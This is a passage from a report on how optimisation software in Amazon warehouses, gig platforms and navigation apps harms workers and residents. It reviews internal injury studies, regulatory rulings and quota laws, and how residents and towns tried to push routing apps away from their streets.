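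For workers who pick items from robotic shelves, the team calculated a highest achievable rate of 341 items an hour, compared with 282 at the time. Reaching that rate without more injuries would have required seven other changes. Amazon would have had to fill every position, which meant 26% more staff than usual, and increase unpaid time off by more than 600%. It would also have had to issue far more written warnings, although the same report linked warnings to injuries. The Senate HELP Committee's staff call this a contradiction, but the model may have included warnings as a way to speed people up, with the extra rest and staff offsetting the harm.

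The team did a similar calculation for packing and judged the necessary changes infeasible in three common jobs. The staff found no evidence that Amazon adopted either plan. They couldn't tell whether 282 and 341 were targets or actual speeds. They also noted that Amazon's ergonomists, who study how work strains the body, took no part in the project.

A navigation app's objective omits the harm to residents of cut-through streets. Amazon's analysts, by contrast, had included injuries in the formula and estimated what it would take to prevent them. Workers who think the company chose wrongly are therefore complaining about misweighting. Adding injuries to the things Amazon measures would not satisfy them, because they want it to accept a lower work rate in exchange for fewer injuries.

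### A limit of 1,940 picks

In about 2021, a separate Amazon team called Project Elderwand tried to work out how many items a person can safely pick from robotic shelves in a day. It estimated that the total pressure on the lower back would exceed the recommended level somewhere between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, and it proposed the top of that range as a limit. With two half-hour breaks, that limit is about 216 picks an hour. The average picker was doing 2,398 a shift, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. At the 341 an hour that Soteria had calculated, a picker would do 3,069 a shift.

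The Elderwand team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains and back injuries, by 19.1%. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a 19.1% reduction, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. The team also estimated that each additional 100 picks raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. If those are relative increases, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3% to 4%. The two estimates may refer to different kinds of risk, but the benefit of the limit is still very uncertain.

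To enforce the limit, the team wanted to adapt software that Amazon already used. Once an hour, it paused a worker's screen for thirty seconds and suggested stretching or breathing exercises. According to an internal document, these "microbreaks" had not reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders. Under Elderwand's proposal, anyone working faster than the limit would have to take a break, and the screen would assign no more work until the break ended.

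The team feared disruption if Amazon introduced the limit at 25 sites at once, so it proposed a smaller trial first, called a pre-pilot. The trial was meant to show how the limit affected operations, and the team acknowledged that the sample would be too small to measure any reduction in injuries. Amazon ran the trial and then dropped the limit.

Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but the testimony its lawyers cite supports a narrower conclusion, that the software could not enforce the limit because of how it sampled people's work. Since the tool could not hold workers to 1,940 picks, the trial provides no evidence about how stopping there would affect their backs. Amazon told the Senate HELP Committee that it had chosen other ways to reduce strain in the job. Four pickers told the committee's staff that Amazon expected 350 to 450 items an hour from them.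 Lowering the expected rate would also have reduced the number of picks, without new software.

Soteria also tested job rotation at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job, and musculoskeletal disorders fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the pilot it was higher than at the start. If the result is right, Amazon could have had far fewer injuries with no lasting loss of speed.

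But the pilot covered only one building for three months. A thousand pickers with Amazon's average injury rate would have about 16 recordable injuries of all kinds in that time, so a fall by half could easily be chance. Amazon considered testing the idea at eight more sites in 2022. It has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the staff could not find out whether this had anything to do with the pilot.

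### Core AI's reply

In 2022 Soteria proposed slowing the robots so that a picker or stower would have 10 to 15 seconds of rest before the next set of shelves arrived. Amazon's head of workplace health and safety asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check the analysis.

Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injury in Soteria's data from May 2020 to March 2022. It found that slower workers were injured more often, with those who averaged 100 items an hour having roughly twice the injury rate of those who averaged 250. Core AI suggested that people differ in skill and in "frailty," which it defined as an intrinsic likelihood of injury, and that less skilled workers are both slower and frailer. It recommended against the pilot, and Amazon cancelled it.

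Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, later testified that Soteria had failed to control for confounding factors, other differences that could affect both speed and injury. He also disagreed that pausing the warnings had caused the fall in injuries. Amazon's spokeswoman, Kelly Nantel, told ABC News that one team had looked for a causal link and another had "evaluated the methodology and findings and determined they weren't valid."

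This criticism is reasonable, and Core AI's result strengthens it. If slow workers get hurt more often for any reason, and warnings go to slow workers, then warned workers will have more injuries even if the warnings do no harm. A third group, Amazon's Business Intelligence team, found a strong correlation between productivity and injuries in robotic warehouses in 2022, but a weak correlation or none in several other kinds of warehouse. An Amazon witness called that study unreliable because it did not account for differences such as how long people had worked there.

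Core AI's comparison between fast and slow workers is open to the same objection. Suppose experienced workers handle 250 items an hour and have 4 injuries per 100 people a year, while new workers handle 150 and have 8. The company then raises everyone's pace by 50 items an hour, and the injury rates rise to 5 and 10. The faster group still has fewer injuries, but the higher pace has raised the injury rate in both groups by a quarter. The employer needs to know how working faster affects the same person's risk of injury, which a comparison between different people can't show.

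Core AI acknowledged that it had no data on the rates workers were expected to reach, and that people with high targets might rush and so have more injuries per item handled. It also acknowledged that it could not follow individuals over time and could only compare a person's speed and injuries on the same day. Some people in the data may therefore have been slow because they were already hurt. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate HELP Committee's staff that he used to pick 212 items an hour but could manage only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Under Core AI's method, he would count as a slow worker who got injured if he reported the pain again.

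Core AI's report also did not assess Soteria's earlier proposals on warnings and time off. Amazon's leaders had rejected those proposals in 2020 because of concerns about productivity, two years before Core AI examined Soteria's methods. Nichols may be right that Soteria's evidence was weak, but the leaders did not give that as their reason in 2020.

Amazon's own ergonomics handbook defines the subject as "fitting the task to the human." Even if frailty explains part of the pattern, an employer who follows that principle would change the job for anyone who can't safely handle 250 items an hour.

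Core AI considered testing more paid breaks or more flexible unpaid time off, but settled on more frequent safety meetings for new workers. These short mid-shift sessions usually include a video on a topic such as lifting, stretching or diet. In a 2023 pilot, workers in their first six months attended one every two weeks instead of every four, and Amazon concluded that this reduced their recordable musculoskeletal injuries. Some workers told the committee's staff that nobody could follow the videos' lifting advice and still make the rate.

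### The Washington State case

The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries tried to legally establish the link between pace and injury. According to a department filing, it issued four citations to Amazon in 2021 and 2022, two for a warehouse in DuPont and one each for a delivery station in Sumner and a warehouse in Kent.

Inspectors spent three days at Kent watching more than 50 people do 12 tasks. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022) describes serious hazards to the back, shoulders, wrists or knees in 10 of the 12. The department fined Amazon $60,000 and called the violation willful because earlier citations had alerted the company to the danger. It suggested remedies such as height-adjustable platforms, powered equipment for heavy pallets and a safe pace for each task. Insurance Journal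 reports that about 40% of the workers the inspectors surveyed had been in pain during the previous week, and two thirds of those had taken medication for it.

Amazon appealed to the state's Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals against all four citations. After months of testimony, Judge Stephen Pfeifer dismissed the citations in July 2024. According to Bend Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), he ruled that Amazon had a robust safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to particular jobs. The department asked the board to review his decision, arguing that injury levels in all its earlier cases had been far below Amazon's. The board refused that October without giving reasons.

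The department then said it would appeal to the state's superior court, which can retry the case on the same evidence. ABC News reported that regulators were appealing in December 2024. No later ruling appears to have been published, so the dismissal stands for now.

Amazon can fairly say that it won the case in which both sides presented their evidence at length. The ruling is also a reminder that a high injury rate and a hazardous-looking task don't prove that the task causes the injuries. Inspectors can observe twisting, reaching and repetition and ask people about pain, but they can't learn from three days of observation how many injuries a slower pace would prevent. Studies such as Soteria's were meant to answer that question. The ruling doesn't make Core AI's comparison any more reliable.

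The department has continued to cite Amazon over the pace of work. In August 2023 it fined the company $85,800 for conditions at a warehouse near Spokane (Rosenblatt, 2023, *Amazon fined again by WA safety regulators over Spokane warehouse work*). It also cited Amazon in Sumner, where it decided that drivers had too little time to lift packages safely (The Columbian, *Amazon forced drivers to work at dangerously fast pace, WA regulator says*). Amazon has appealed the Sumner citation. Federal safety regulators had also cited ten Amazon sites, and they settled those cases in December 2024 with an agreement that covers the whole company (OSHA, 2024, *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement*).

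### Speed, repetition or fear

No one has yet proven how many of Amazon's injuries come from the pace of work, or which part of that pace causes them. Pickers may hurt their backs because they make too many movements in a shift, rest too little between them, or move carelessly for fear of a warning. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Elderwand's limit would have reduced repetition. Job rotation also does this, while still letting people pick fast. Slowing the robots would add rest, and ending speed warnings would remove the fear but leave the targets in place. In Soteria, injuries fell when Amazon had relaxed several of these pressures at once.

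An experiment could separate them, but Amazon would need to assign whole warehouses to different paces at random and keep each at its assigned pace for months. Turning a slower pace on and off on alternate days, as Google did with its routing changes, would not work well because a strained back can take weeks or months to develop. An injury on a slow day might come from the fast days before it.

The experiment would also have to be large, because recordable injuries are uncommon in any one month. At Amazon's 2023 rate, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in injuries would need about 5,400 full-time workers in each group for a year, and more if some warehouses are already much safer than others. Amazon employs more than 740,000 people in its American warehouses, so it could run such a trial with a small share of these workers. The robot pilot it cancelled in 2022 could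 have been a first step.

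## What regulators and courts found about quotas, monitoring and routing

Decisions by regulators and courts are good evidence of how a system worked, because regulators can demand records that companies don't publish and courts hear the company's side before they rule. The decisions are weaker evidence of harm, because a regulator usually has to show that a company broke a rule, not how many people were hurt. How a company responds to an official order is also evidence of whether anyone can correct a system already in use.

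Some rules make a company disclose its target but leave it free to choose that target. Others limit the target or the measurements behind it. A third kind gives people a right to human review, so they can challenge the software's decisions about them.

### California's written quotas

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It requires employers to tell warehouse workers in writing how many tasks they must perform per hour and what discipline they could face for falling short. It also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

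In May 2024 California's Labor Commissioner cited Amazon over two warehouses east of Los Angeles, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. According to 404 Media, the commissioner counted 46,697 violations at one and 12,320 at the other, and fined Amazon $100 for each. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) gives the total as $5,901,700.

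Fortune (2024) reported the case as an allegation that Amazon had endangered workers by pushing them too hard. The violations were narrower and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024), concerned managers' failure to adequately explain workers' quotas. The citations are evidence that workers lacked a clear written target, but they don't show that the target was too high.

Amazon argued that it didn't need a quota system because it compared workers with their peers. The commissioner rejected this argument because the law counts any required pace as a quota if missing it can lead to discipline. An employer that warns the slowest 5% of workers each week can truthfully say it has no fixed quota, but every worker still has to reach a minimum that nobody can know until the week is over.

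To give those workers a number in advance, the employer would have to fix one for a while, so a rate based on colleagues' pace could no longer rise automatically. A disclosure rule can therefore change the objective as well as reveal it if the regulator insists on an actual number, although the employer could still choose a high one.

KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reports that the commissioner's office had contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those breaking the law correct their practices first. The commissioner said Amazon "declined to engage." The number of other employers that corrected their practices is not public, but if most did, their compliance may matter more than the citations. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, reports that Amazon appealed. No decision appears to have been published.

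### Washington's first citations

Washington's law took effect in July 2024 and applies to warehouses with more than 100 employees, or to employers with more than 1,000 statewide. A quota must leave time for meals, rest and using the toilet, for walking to and from each, and for fetching tools or safety equipment. Employers can't discipline a worker for missing a quota that the employer did not properly disclose.

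Washington State's first citations, in April 2025, went to a Safeway distribution centre in Auburn. The Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) describes a site that often tracked breaks, movements and other activities to the minute and enforced strict quotas that changed frequently. Safeway had given workers no written description of their quota and no time to use the toilet outside scheduled breaks. The pace in the produce department required rapid heavy lifting. The department fined Safeway $11,700 for the safety violations and $15,000 for the other violations, and Safeway appealed both.

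Inspectors can prove that a quota leaves no time for toilet breaks more easily than they can prove that its speed caused an injury, because they only need to compare the quota with the length of the shift. The citation about heavy lifting may be harder to defend on appeal because it is more like the department's case against Amazon, in which a judge found the link between the work and injuries unproven.

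The allowance also doesn't reduce the strain of the work unless the employer lowers the total number of items. Suppose a worker has nine working hours and a quota of 1,800 items, or 200 an hour, with no time for the toilet. Two visits take twelve minutes in total, so the worker has to handle the items in 8.8 hours, at about 205 an hour. The employer could comply by subtracting the twelve minutes and setting the rate at 205. The worker would no longer risk a warning for going to the toilet, but would still handle 1,800 items at the same pace.

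No published study appears to have measured whether injuries fell under any of the quota laws. Researchers could attempt one with difference-in-differences, because the laws took effect at different times and large warehouses file injury totals with the federal government every year. They would have to separate the laws' effects from those of Amazon's own safety programmes and changes in staffing, and check that employers hadn't started recording injuries differently. Without such a study, the citations show only that some employers had not changed their quotas as the laws required.

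### Amazon's scanners in France

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, examined how Amazon measured warehouse work rather than how much work it demanded. It inspected Amazon's French logistics company in November 2019, after press reports. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators through workers' scanners, and supervisors could see the time of each scan, a worker's latest error and any interruption in scanning.

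CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains its objections to three indicators:

- "Stow Machine Gun" recorded an error when someone shelving goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" flagged a scanner that had been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify a scanner system. But it considered these three measures excessive, because Amazon already had many other real-time figures and employees might have to explain even very short pauses. It also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed figures for 31 days, when weekly totals would have been enough to plan work or see who needed training. In December 2023 it fined Amazon €32 million, partly for faults in the company's video surveillance and in what it told temporary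 workers.

Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect. It said the idle-time measure helped staff find problems in the supply chain, including safety problems, and the scanning measure identified people working too fast to inspect a parcel or keep a good posture. A company that rewards speed may well need such a check, but an alert for scans less than 1.25 seconds apart can catch only extreme haste. A worker who scans an item every ten seconds for a whole shift never triggers it, even if their back is tired.

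On 23 December 2025, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, largely agreed with Amazon about the indicators, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). The court held that the measures of scanning speed and inactivity were lawful, because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or excessively harm workers' privacy, health or safety. But it upheld the objection to keeping the data for 31 days, and it cut the fine to €15 million.

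According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, the court found that the scanning alert didn't oblige anyone to work at a particular speed and that the idle-time alert didn't govern legally required breaks. The court also described the latency measure as covering only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks, which is much narrower than the CNIL's account. So even after years of investigation, the court and the CNIL disagreed partly about what the system did.

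During the case, Amazon promised to drop the scanning alert and raise the idle-time threshold from ten minutes to thirty, which shows that it could change the system without waiting for a court. But after the ruling, French data protection law no longer gives Amazon a reason to keep that promise. The surviving part of the decision limits how long Amazon may store the figures, so a supervisor can still use the current day's figures to tell a worker to hurry.

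### Riders' scores in Italy

Deliveroo's Italian app used to rank its riders and let those with better scores book shifts first. Riders lost reliability points if they cancelled a booked shift late or didn't turn up. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalized riders who missed work, because it cut their access to shifts even if they had been ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

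Deliveroo used the score to identify reliable riders, but it was the wrong measure because it counted absences regardless of the reason. The court noted that the company corrected scores in a few circumstances, such as an injury at work, and reasoned that it had chosen to ignore other good reasons for absence. Deliveroo replied that it no longer used the system and that nobody had shown a real case of discrimination. The judge had assessed how the rule worked and did not need to find a rider who had lost a shift by striking. The ruling is therefore strong evidence about the system's design, but weak evidence about how many riders it hurt.

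Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, also used a score to decide which riders could book shifts first. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined it €2.6 million. The authority found that Foodinho had not properly explained the system to riders, ensured that its results were accurate, or given riders an adequate way to have a person review a decision. It ordered the company to fix these faults.

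In 2024 the authority fined Foodinho again, for €5 million. It had opened the second investigation after a rider died in a crash in Florence and the company sent his account an automatic message saying it had deactivated him for breaking its terms. The authority again found faults in how Foodinho handled automated decisions, and it ordered the company to have qualified staff review decisions to block an account. The second fine shows that the first fine and its list of corrections had not made the system lawful three years later. It doesn't prove that Foodinho ignored the first order, because some of the violations were new, including the use of facial recognition.

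### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 to set common rules for companies that organize work through apps. Around 43 million people in the EU do such work. If such a company controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. It also regulates the software, with rules of all three types.

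Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters their automated decision systems use and how important each one is, so a rider could learn that cancellations lower a score and how heavily they count. Article 12 forbids platforms from using these systems in a way that puts undue pressure on employees or endangers their health. This could cover pressure from delivery deadlines, which China's rules address directly, but courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue.

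Articles 10 and 11 require human oversight. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, with worker representatives taking part. Platforms must have enough trained staff to do this, and those staff must be able to override the software without being punished for it. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. A worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

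Review can correct mistaken deactivations. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite its survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey can't show how many of the rest were also innocent, but companies reverse their own decisions often enough to justify having a person review them.

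Reviewing individual decisions helps much less when the objective is the problem. Suppose a rider loses shifts because absences through illness brought their score below the threshold. A reviewer who checks whether the software added up the points correctly will confirm the decision, and will do the same for the next ill rider. The two-yearly evaluation could reveal the pattern, because it considers many decisions together, but only if somebody compares riders who were ill with those who weren't.

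*Data Laws at Work* (2025), an essay in the Yale Law Journal, also gives reasons to doubt the value of disclosure. Ride-hailing drivers in Europe spent years in court to get information from Uber and Ola about pay and dismissals. They won, but the essay finds that they could not use what they learned to reduce the harm systematically. It argues that workers can't freely refuse an employer's system even when they understand it, and that laws should restrict harmful practices directly. It also warns that software that judges people by comparing them with one another creates harms that older labour laws don't address. Amazon's peer comparison in California is an example.

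Disclosure seems most useful when workers or inspectors can compare the target with a limit. The drivers who sued had a right to the information, but often no rule prohibited what it revealed. Their lawsuits alone can't show that disclosure never works. Washington's law provides both the information and a rule, so a worker who learns that a quota leaves no time for breaks can point to the rule that forbids it.

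Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions fear some governments will use the change to weaken existing labour laws.

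France and Germany missed the deadline. In September, Germany's upper house asked the government for a bill, but Eurofound (2026), the EU's agency for research on working conditions, found that no draft had appeared. German officials were also considering a ban on subcontracting in platform work. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support such a ban for food delivery. If a subcontractor employs the riders while the platform's software directs them, it is harder to hold anyone responsible for both.

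The European Commission can take countries to court if they are late in putting the directive into national law. It took Germany to court over a delayed law protecting whistleblowers, and Germany had to pay €34 million. Nobody can yet measure the directive's effect on workers. The directive covers only people who work through platforms, and Adams-Prassl points out in *Regulating AI at Work* that other workers face the same harms without its protection. Those workers would include a warehouse employee with a conventional contract.

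### Rules for route planners

Authorities have done less about navigation apps, and most of their rules add information or constraints. A 2022 EU regulation on real-time traffic information requires road authorities to share the digital data they hold on matters such as closures, speed limits and access restrictions, and requires companies that use the data to process updates promptly. This should help a town whose closure is missing from the apps' maps, but the town still needs the legal power to close the road, which Leonia turned out to lack.

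France went further in its Climate and Resilience Law of 2021, which requires route planners to tell users about the environmental impact of their trips. The law also requires them not to favour heavy use of minor roads that were not designed for intensive through traffic. This second duty addresses a harm to residents that the apps' objective omits, and it applies nationwide, so a town does not have to win its own dispute with the companies.

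The law is hard to enforce because no single route breaks it. One car on a village street is harmless, but an app can send 500 cars there by giving each driver a reasonable suggestion. An inspector would need to know how many drivers received that suggestion, which only the company can count, and how much traffic the road was designed to carry. Outsiders could still do a partial test by requesting the same trips at busy hours and measuring how much of each route uses minor roads. Cornacchia and colleagues collected routes from four services in a similar way for their simulations. Neither the French government nor independent researchers appear to have published such a test, so it is unknown whether the law has moved any traffic.

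### Fines compared with gains

Authorities rarely publish an estimate of what a company gained from the practice they punished. The CNIL came closest when it concluded that the monitoring had contributed directly to Amazon's economic gains and given it an advantage over competitors. It considered this when setting the fine, but its account of the decision gives no figure for the gain.

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 workers who each earn $25 an hour and work 40 hours a week. Its weekly wage bill is $1 million, so a quota that makes everyone 1% faster saves about $10,000 a week. A $26,700 penalty like Safeway's would cancel less than three weeks of that saving. Amazon's $5.9 million California penalty covered two sites with thousands of workers. With 5,000 workers, the same 1% would save about $50,000 a week, and the penalty would cancel more than two years of savings.

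An employer's response to a fine depends on the cost of complying. Writing down a quota costs almost nothing, so even a modest fine should persuade a company to do it, unless it has another reason to avoid a fixed number. Slowing the work reduces output every week, so a company that considers only money will accept a small fine instead, just as it may prefer to pay a premium for changing a shift under a Fair Workweek law. The Washington fines are therefore too small on their own to make a company slow a profitable line, although an order to remove the hazard could, if it survives the appeal.

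Authorities have sought larger penalties in other cases. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo for treating riders as self-employed. Part of the Glovo sum is unpaid social security contributions, so it would recover money the company saved as well as punish it. No similar calculation exists for the money a company saves by using a quota, because the authority would first have to work out how much slower the warehouse would have run without it.

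## How affected people reported harm and tried to change the systems

Fines and court rulings usually come years after the harm, but residents notice the extra cars at once when a routing app sends drivers down their street as a shortcut. Many complained to the app's makers or the city, or tried to trick the software into sending drivers elsewhere. Workers could turn to managers, regulators and sometimes a scheduling law. News interviews, forum posts and one large interview study show what happened to such complaints, but not how common those outcomes were.

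### False accident reports

When traffic filled the side streets of Sherman Oaks, some residents planned to report fake crashes and jams to Waze so that it would steer drivers away. An Associated Press story, which TheBlaze published as *People Who Live in Los Angeles Are Furious* (2014), reported that the traffic was still there months later. None of the angry residents in the story admitted to filing a false report, though most had heard that someone else had.

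Timothy Connor, the Maryland resident who counted a vehicle every two seconds, admitted filing false traffic reports. The Daily Herald's *Traffic-weary homeowners and Waze are at war, again* describes what he and his neighbours tried first. He complained to the town's public works and police departments. He put out two plastic figures warning drivers to watch for children, but a car hit one and somebody stole the other. Neighbours put up "No Through Traffic" signs, and their councilman phoned Google and used the apps' feedback feature to point out the official detour. When the traffic continued, Connor began reporting a wreck, a speed trap or some other blockage every rush hour. This made little difference, and within two weeks his reports had stopped appearing on the map.

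Waze checks reports against what other drivers do. According to Waze's *Report road closures*, a reported closure changes the reporter's own route immediately, but it appears on the map only after more users report it, and disappears once users start driving along the road. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waze gives more weight to experienced users than to a homeowner who has just installed the app. Waze can detect that a phone isn't moving, and it suspends users it suspects of tampering. Other drivers don't have to contradict a false report, because their phones show that they got through. False reports therefore probably fail fastest on the streets with the most app traffic, where residents have the most reason to file them.

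Waze had good reason to reject these reports, since drivers need to know about real crashes. But the check only establishes whether cars can get through, which Connor had never disputed. He wanted fewer cars, and he couldn't convey that by reporting a wreck or a closure. Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) point out in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* that Waze has no explicit way to get feedback from people who are affected by its routes but don't use the app.

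Some affected people also use the routing app. Richard Close, president of the Sherman Oaks Homeowners Association, told the Associated Press that he relied on it to find the fastest way through the neighbourhood on the other side of the hill. If a company inferred what residents want only from how they drive, it would count Close's trips as evidence in favour of side-street shortcuts.

### Requests to map editors

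Residents can also ask for a change openly. Anyone can suggest a correction in Waze's map editor. According to Waze, volunteer editors in the area review it and email their decision. Other residents post on the company's forum. In *Request for help*, a resident of Lithia Springs, Georgia, suggested three remedies for cut-through traffic, including a lower routing priority for the street. The resident was told that Waze can't restrict traffic where the law doesn't, and to try local government instead. *Avoiding Neighborhood Cut Throughs*, another forum post, got much the same answer.

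In *WAZE RESPONSIBLE FOR HIT and RUNS*, Helen Craig asked Waze to adjust its algorithm because through traffic had been hitting vehicles on her street. The reply referred her to her municipality and said that drivers, not Waze, are legally responsible for obeying traffic laws. People from a historic district of Atlanta asked for the same kind of change in *PLEASE PLEASE LISTEN TO US*, a thread in Waze's suggestion box, and two of them began by saying how much they loved the app.

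*When Waze discovers your neighborhood and decides it's a "top shortcut"* gives one map editor's view of the problem. Editors hear residents' complaints and are tempted to alter the map, but they can't invent a restriction on a street that is open and legal. The rule is sensible, because drivers couldn't trust a map on which volunteers closed streets as a favour. However, it leaves editors unable to give residents what they want, which is a change to the software's objective, because editors can change only the constraints.

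A request to change a map can work if it fits the map's rules. In *Can someone please help edit a local traffic only section?*, a Californian asked for a change and an editor made it. The resident later reported far less traffic, but this is one person's impression, since nobody counted the cars. Apple Maps, and possibly Google Maps, still sent drivers through.

### Cities and app makers

City officials could reach the companies more easily than residents could, but they had no more say over the apps' objective. *Waze and other traffic dodging apps prompt cities to game the algorithms* (2017) reports that when Noe Veloso, the principal transportation engineer in Fremont, California, contacted the app makers, they told him that they try to prevent congestion by distributing traffic over all public streets, including quiet residential ones. Fremont then banned certain turns during commuting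 hours on its busiest cut-through routes. It also joined Waze's Connected Citizens Program, in which cities give Waze information about closures and signs and receive anonymous traffic data.

The turn bans were effective, and Waze took them into account. But Veloso told KALW that Google Maps was still sending many users to the restricted route, and that after driving that far, they would risk making the banned turn if no police officer was there.

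Waze says that a street closure submitted through a city's data feed or the map editor appears on its map within one to four minutes, while an emailed one can take two business days. A city can use these channels to report that a street is closed, but not that it has become too busy. The data Waze sends back may not help much either. Los Angeles County received reports of crashes, stopped vehicles and other hazards, but the county wouldn't be able to work out from these how many drivers Waze had sent down a particular street.

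Some officials wanted the routing to change. WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled? Not Since Waze Came to Los Angeles* (2016) mentions a councilman's proposal to press Waze to avoid small neighbourhood streets. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a complaint that the apps "are out of our jurisdiction" and gives Waze's reply that public roads are for all citizens. A defender of the company could add that an elected council, which answers to both drivers and residents, can judge better than a software firm which streets to close.

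Councils can reduce the traffic that navigation apps send down small streets, but slowly. Newtown, Connecticut, studied its traffic for about a year before making Hall Lane one-way. According to Communications of the ACM, the change has helped to eliminate app traffic there and has not yet caused problems on neighbouring small streets.

Even simple errors can be hard to correct. In *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*, Kast and Oldani (2026) report that a man near Detroit couldn't get the apps to stop doing this. No driver wants to end up on a lawn, so the cause is presumably a map error rather than a disagreement about the objective.

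### Slowing the roads of Leonia

Kulynych and colleagues assume that the company won't help. They propose "protective optimization technologies", with which affected people change the conditions a system responds to and leave the system itself alone. Suppose people can change its inputs from x to x′ at a cost C. The provider then chooses the settings θ′ that maximize its own gain U under the new inputs. The affected people look for a cheap change that makes the provider's best choice good for them as well:

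minimize C(x → x′) and maximize B(θ′), where θ′ maximizes U(x′, θ).

Uber drivers have informally coordinated to switch off their apps at the same time, which creates a shortage and raises fares. People have also tried to divert traffic by reporting false accidents to routing apps. These reports fail because data from the next driver's phone shows traffic moving normally, whereas a speed bump slows that driver too.

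Kulynych and colleagues worked out what Leonia, whose street closures a court had struck down, could do with slower roads. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn the town's map into a graph of 251 junctions and 661 road segments, and estimate the time each segment takes from its length, its type and the delay at junctions.
2. Assume that Waze sends drivers through town whenever the quickest path between the two highway ramps takes less time than the highway, t*.
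3. Let the town slow any segment by a fixed percentage, using speed limits, traffic lights, stop signs or bumps, and set the cost of changing a segment equal to its length.
4. Find the cheapest set of segments to slow so that no path through town takes less than t*.

Let μₛ equal 1 if the town slows segment s and 0 if not. If cₛ is the segment's length, tₛ its present travel time and Δₛ the added time, the program must

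minimize Σₛ cₛμₛ

subject to Σ (tₛ + μₛΔₛ) ≥ t* along every path from one ramp to the other.

A town has too many paths to list, so the program gives each junction a number instead. Along any segment, the number can rise by at most the time the segment takes. If the exit's number is at least t* higher than the entrance's, every path between them takes at least t*.

Crossing Leonia normally takes four minutes, so in this model Waze starts sending drivers through the town when the highway slows to about 31 miles an hour. If the town can make its road segments take 25% longer, that threshold drops to 26 miles an hour, and if it can make them take 75% longer, to 19. A rough calculation supports the figure of 26. About one of the four minutes is spent getting between the highway and the town, and making the other three 25% longer gives a total of 4.75 minutes, which is how long the highway takes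 at 26 miles an hour. For Lieusaint, a larger town in France, the 75% plan lowers the threshold from 16 miles an hour to below 10. No change to a town's roads will keep drivers away if the highway comes to a standstill.

The changes also slow residents, who use the same streets. Kulynych and colleagues measured this delay as the percentage increase in the average travel time between any two points in town. It was much higher with the 75% plan than with gentler ones, and higher in Lieusaint than in Leonia. But the program minimizes the length of road that the town alters, not the delay. From the residents' point of view, that is the wrong thing to minimize, because the program might slow a short street that everyone uses to avoid changing a long one that hardly anyone uses.

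Kulynych and colleagues tested the plan on a map, not in Leonia. They didn't know Waze's routing rule, and their test assumed that travel times stay the same however many cars arrive. On a real street, extra traffic would itself slow the shortcut.

### Moving harm to the next town

The plan counts as a success if no through traffic enters Leonia. Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the cars would probably go elsewhere, but the plan gives no weight to streets outside the town. Its objective therefore leaves out the residents of other towns, much as a navigation app's objective leaves out residents in general.

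The second example, a simulated bank, also shifts harm. Volunteers take out and repay ten carefully chosen loans, and the bank's software learns from the results. Wrongful refusals to applicants with little money in their accounts fall by nine, but the bank also approves more loans that borrowers can't repay.

If every town near a highway used the same method, traffic would end up wherever people were least able to respond. Leonia has a council that can change its speed limits, for example, while Connor had only a phone. Kulynych and colleagues warn that in such an arms race, those with the most knowledge and resources are likely to win, although people with less power may need the method most.

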